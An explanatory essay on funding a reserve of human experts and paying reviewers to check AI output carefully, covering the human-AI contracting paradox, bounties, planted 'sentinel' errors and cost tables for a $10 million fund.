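The US government helps sustain the shrinking profession of merchant mariners through the Maritime Security Program. It pays the owners of some American-flagged cargo ships a yearly fee per ship, and in return it can call on the ships in a war or national emergency. In peacetime the ships carry ordinary cargo with American crews, so the crews keep working at sea and the owners' customers cover part of the cost.

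A funder could copy this by paying hospitals to keep some clinics where doctors make their own diagnosis before consulting AI. Patients would still get care, so the fee would only need to cover the extra time and any loss of quality. A flat fee per clinic would let a hospital collect the same amount with fewer doctors, so the contract should specify how many doctors will practise in each clinic and for how long.

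### Why careful reviewers become expensive

Paying people to be present doesn't ensure that they look carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have shown that motivating reviewers by paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative calls this the human-AI contracting paradox in its summary of their work.

Suppose a physician needs ten minutes to check an AI system's answer, which costs her $15 of time at $90 an hour, and she always finds the error if there is one. The hospital can see whether the answer she approved was right but not whether she checked it, so it pays her for each right answer.

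If the system is wrong one time in ten, she can approve everything unread and be right 90% of the time. Checking raises her chance of being paid by ten percentage points, which is worth $15 of effort only if the hospital pays her at least $150 for a right answer. If the system is wrong one time in a thousand, the hospital has to pay her $15,000 for each right answer, including the 999 in every thousand that the system got right without her.

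Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Let p be the chance that the AI system is wrong. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, and reviewers value every dollar equally, then keeping up any given level of effort requires

expected pay ≥ C / p

where C depends on the level of effort. Cleverer rules, such as a large bonus for a high overall score, may do better. But Yin and colleagues show that under any rule based only on right and wrong final answers, pay must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). This is much slower growth. If errors go from one in ten to one in a thousand, 1/p rises 100-fold but its logarithm only triples. It still has no upper limit, though, and the proof also covers random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers.

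The result depends on some strong assumptions, including that pay can't fall below zero. If the hospital could fine the physician $15,000 for each error she missed, it could pay her $15 per answer and she would still have a reason to check. Few people would sign that contract, although personal liability for malpractice is a milder version of it.

The theory also assumes that reviewers weigh only pay against effort. But a physician may check carefully because she would be horrified to approve a lethal dose. The Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, though it offers no measurements. Even a conscientious physician can get tired or complacent after hundreds of correct answers from the AI, and higher pay might not help much.

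The hospital could instead pay a bounty for each real error she catches. The theorem would not apply, because her pay would depend on the AI system's mistakes as well as on her final answers. With one error in a thousand answers, a bounty of $15,000 would average $15 per answer checked. But if she worked 224 hours a year, the minimum for a reactor operator on 8-hour shifts, she could check only 1,344 answers. She would have about a one in four chance of encountering no errors and earning nothing that year.

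According to the Wharton summary, a rational manager might respond to the paradox by delaying the use of better AI, relying on AI alone, or even choosing a less reliable system to keep people alert. The summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look. For example, if most errors occurred in drug doses, a hospital could have its physician check only those.

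### Planted errors as a reason to look

Yin and colleagues propose "sentinel tasks", in which the employer deliberately makes the AI system's output wrong on a small share of tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting each of these errors. The planted errors are meant to give reviewers a reason to make an effort, though planted errors can also be used to measure skill.

Suppose 5% of the answers in the hospital contain a planted error. A $300 bonus for each one she catches gives the physician $15 on average per answer she checks, enough to make checking worthwhile. The table compares this with paying her for right answers.

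| How often the AI system is wrong | Pay per answer if she is paid for right answers | Average pay per answer with 5% planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $150 | $15 |
| 1 in 100 | $1,500 | $15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $15,000 | $15 |

The second column grows without limit, while the third stays the same because the hospital controls how often she sees a planted error. She would see about 67 planted errors in 1,344 answers a year, so her income would also be much steadier than with a bounty for real errors.

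Yin and colleagues express this as a condition for the reviewer's best level of effort, e:

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here ρ is the share of tasks with planted errors, b is the bonus and μ(b) is how much she values it. The left side is what she expects to gain from a little more effort, since q′(e) is how much that effort improves her chance of correcting an error. The right side, c′(e), is the burden that extra effort puts on her. The AI system's error rate, p, does not appear in the equation. In the simplest example, the share of errors she corrects equals ρ × μ(b), so a bonus she values twice as much would double that share, up to a maximum of 100%.

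The bonus also favours skilled reviewers. In this example, the physician earns $90 an hour. Someone who could find only half of the planted errors would earn $45 and might well look for other work. A hospital that relied on bonuses alone could lose trainees this way, so it should probably pay them a salary.

Making good planted errors takes work. If they look different from the system's natural mistakes, reviewers will learn to spot the fakes and miss the real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that people have already corrected, though a very good system produces few of these. An employer that doesn't control the AI system can add tasks the system is known to fail, but then reviewers see an unrepresentative mix. In a hospital, someone also has to remove any planted error the physician misses before it reaches a patient. Using old cases for practice avoids that danger, as long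 as the physician can't tell them from live ones.

### What $10 million a year would buy

Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter come to 224 hours a year. At $90 an hour, the median rate for red-teaming on the AI training platforms, that costs $20,160 per expert. A fund of $10 million a year could pay 496 experts to stay in practice.

The table shows how the number changes with higher pay and overheads. The overheads are half of the experts' pay, roughly the same proportion that Mercor's customers pay on top of its contractors' earnings. They would cover recruiting the experts, preparing cases and running the yearly tests.

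| | $90 an hour | $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per expert per year | $20,160 | $44,800 |
| Experts for $10 million, without overheads | 496 | 223 |
| Cost per expert with overheads | $30,240 | $67,200 |
| Experts for $10 million, with overheads | 330 | 148 |

The $200 rate is probably more realistic for senior doctors and lawyers, who can already earn $180 or $141 an hour on the best-paying platforms. With overheads, the same money buys less than a third as much as first estimated. If AI reduced the demand for these experts elsewhere, they might accept lower rates, but more of them would need the fund's money to stay in practice.

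Unlike an antibiotic in storage, the experts would also be useful while they waited. If 496 of them spent all their paid hours checking live answers, at ten minutes per answer, they would check about 667,000 a year. The real number would be lower because some of their time should go to planted errors and unaided work.

In an emergency, 496 experts working 40 hours a week could do about nine times their normal amount of checking. Their pay would be nearly $1.8 million a week, so the fund would need a separate emergency budget. The experts' main employers would also have to release them. A hospital might refuse during an outage that affected its own AI system, so the contract should settle this in advance.

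A funder would spend less by letting most experts fall out of practice and retraining them when the AI system fails. Retraining would cost $7,200 per expert if the reactor operators' 40 supervised hours were enough and each expert had one supervisor on the same pay. But the help would arrive at least a week late, and 40 hours might be far too little for someone who had been away for years. Since the supervisors would have to be in practice already, a funder could keep a small group fully in practice and use it to retrain a larger one, if the checking could wait a few weeks.

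The fund could save more by not paying for practice that experts already get. A doctor who spends every week diagnosing patients without AI may need only the yearly test and a small retainer. Paying her for another 224 hours of practice might take time away from her patients. The money would be better spent on a radiologist whose hospital has automated most scan reading. The fund would have to ask experts how they normally work, and update its list as AI changes their jobs.

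None of these estimates includes the cost of training replacements. If careers last 30 years, about 17 of the 496 experts will retire each year. A student might accept the cost of training if she expected a normal career in medicine or science, with the reserve as a sideline. If that career had mostly disappeared, neither 224 paid hours a year nor an initial three-year contract like the NHS's would persuade her. If the fund had to cover the full cost of training, at $500,000 per person as in the earlier virologist example, 17 replacements a year would cost $8.5 million, nearly doubling its budget.
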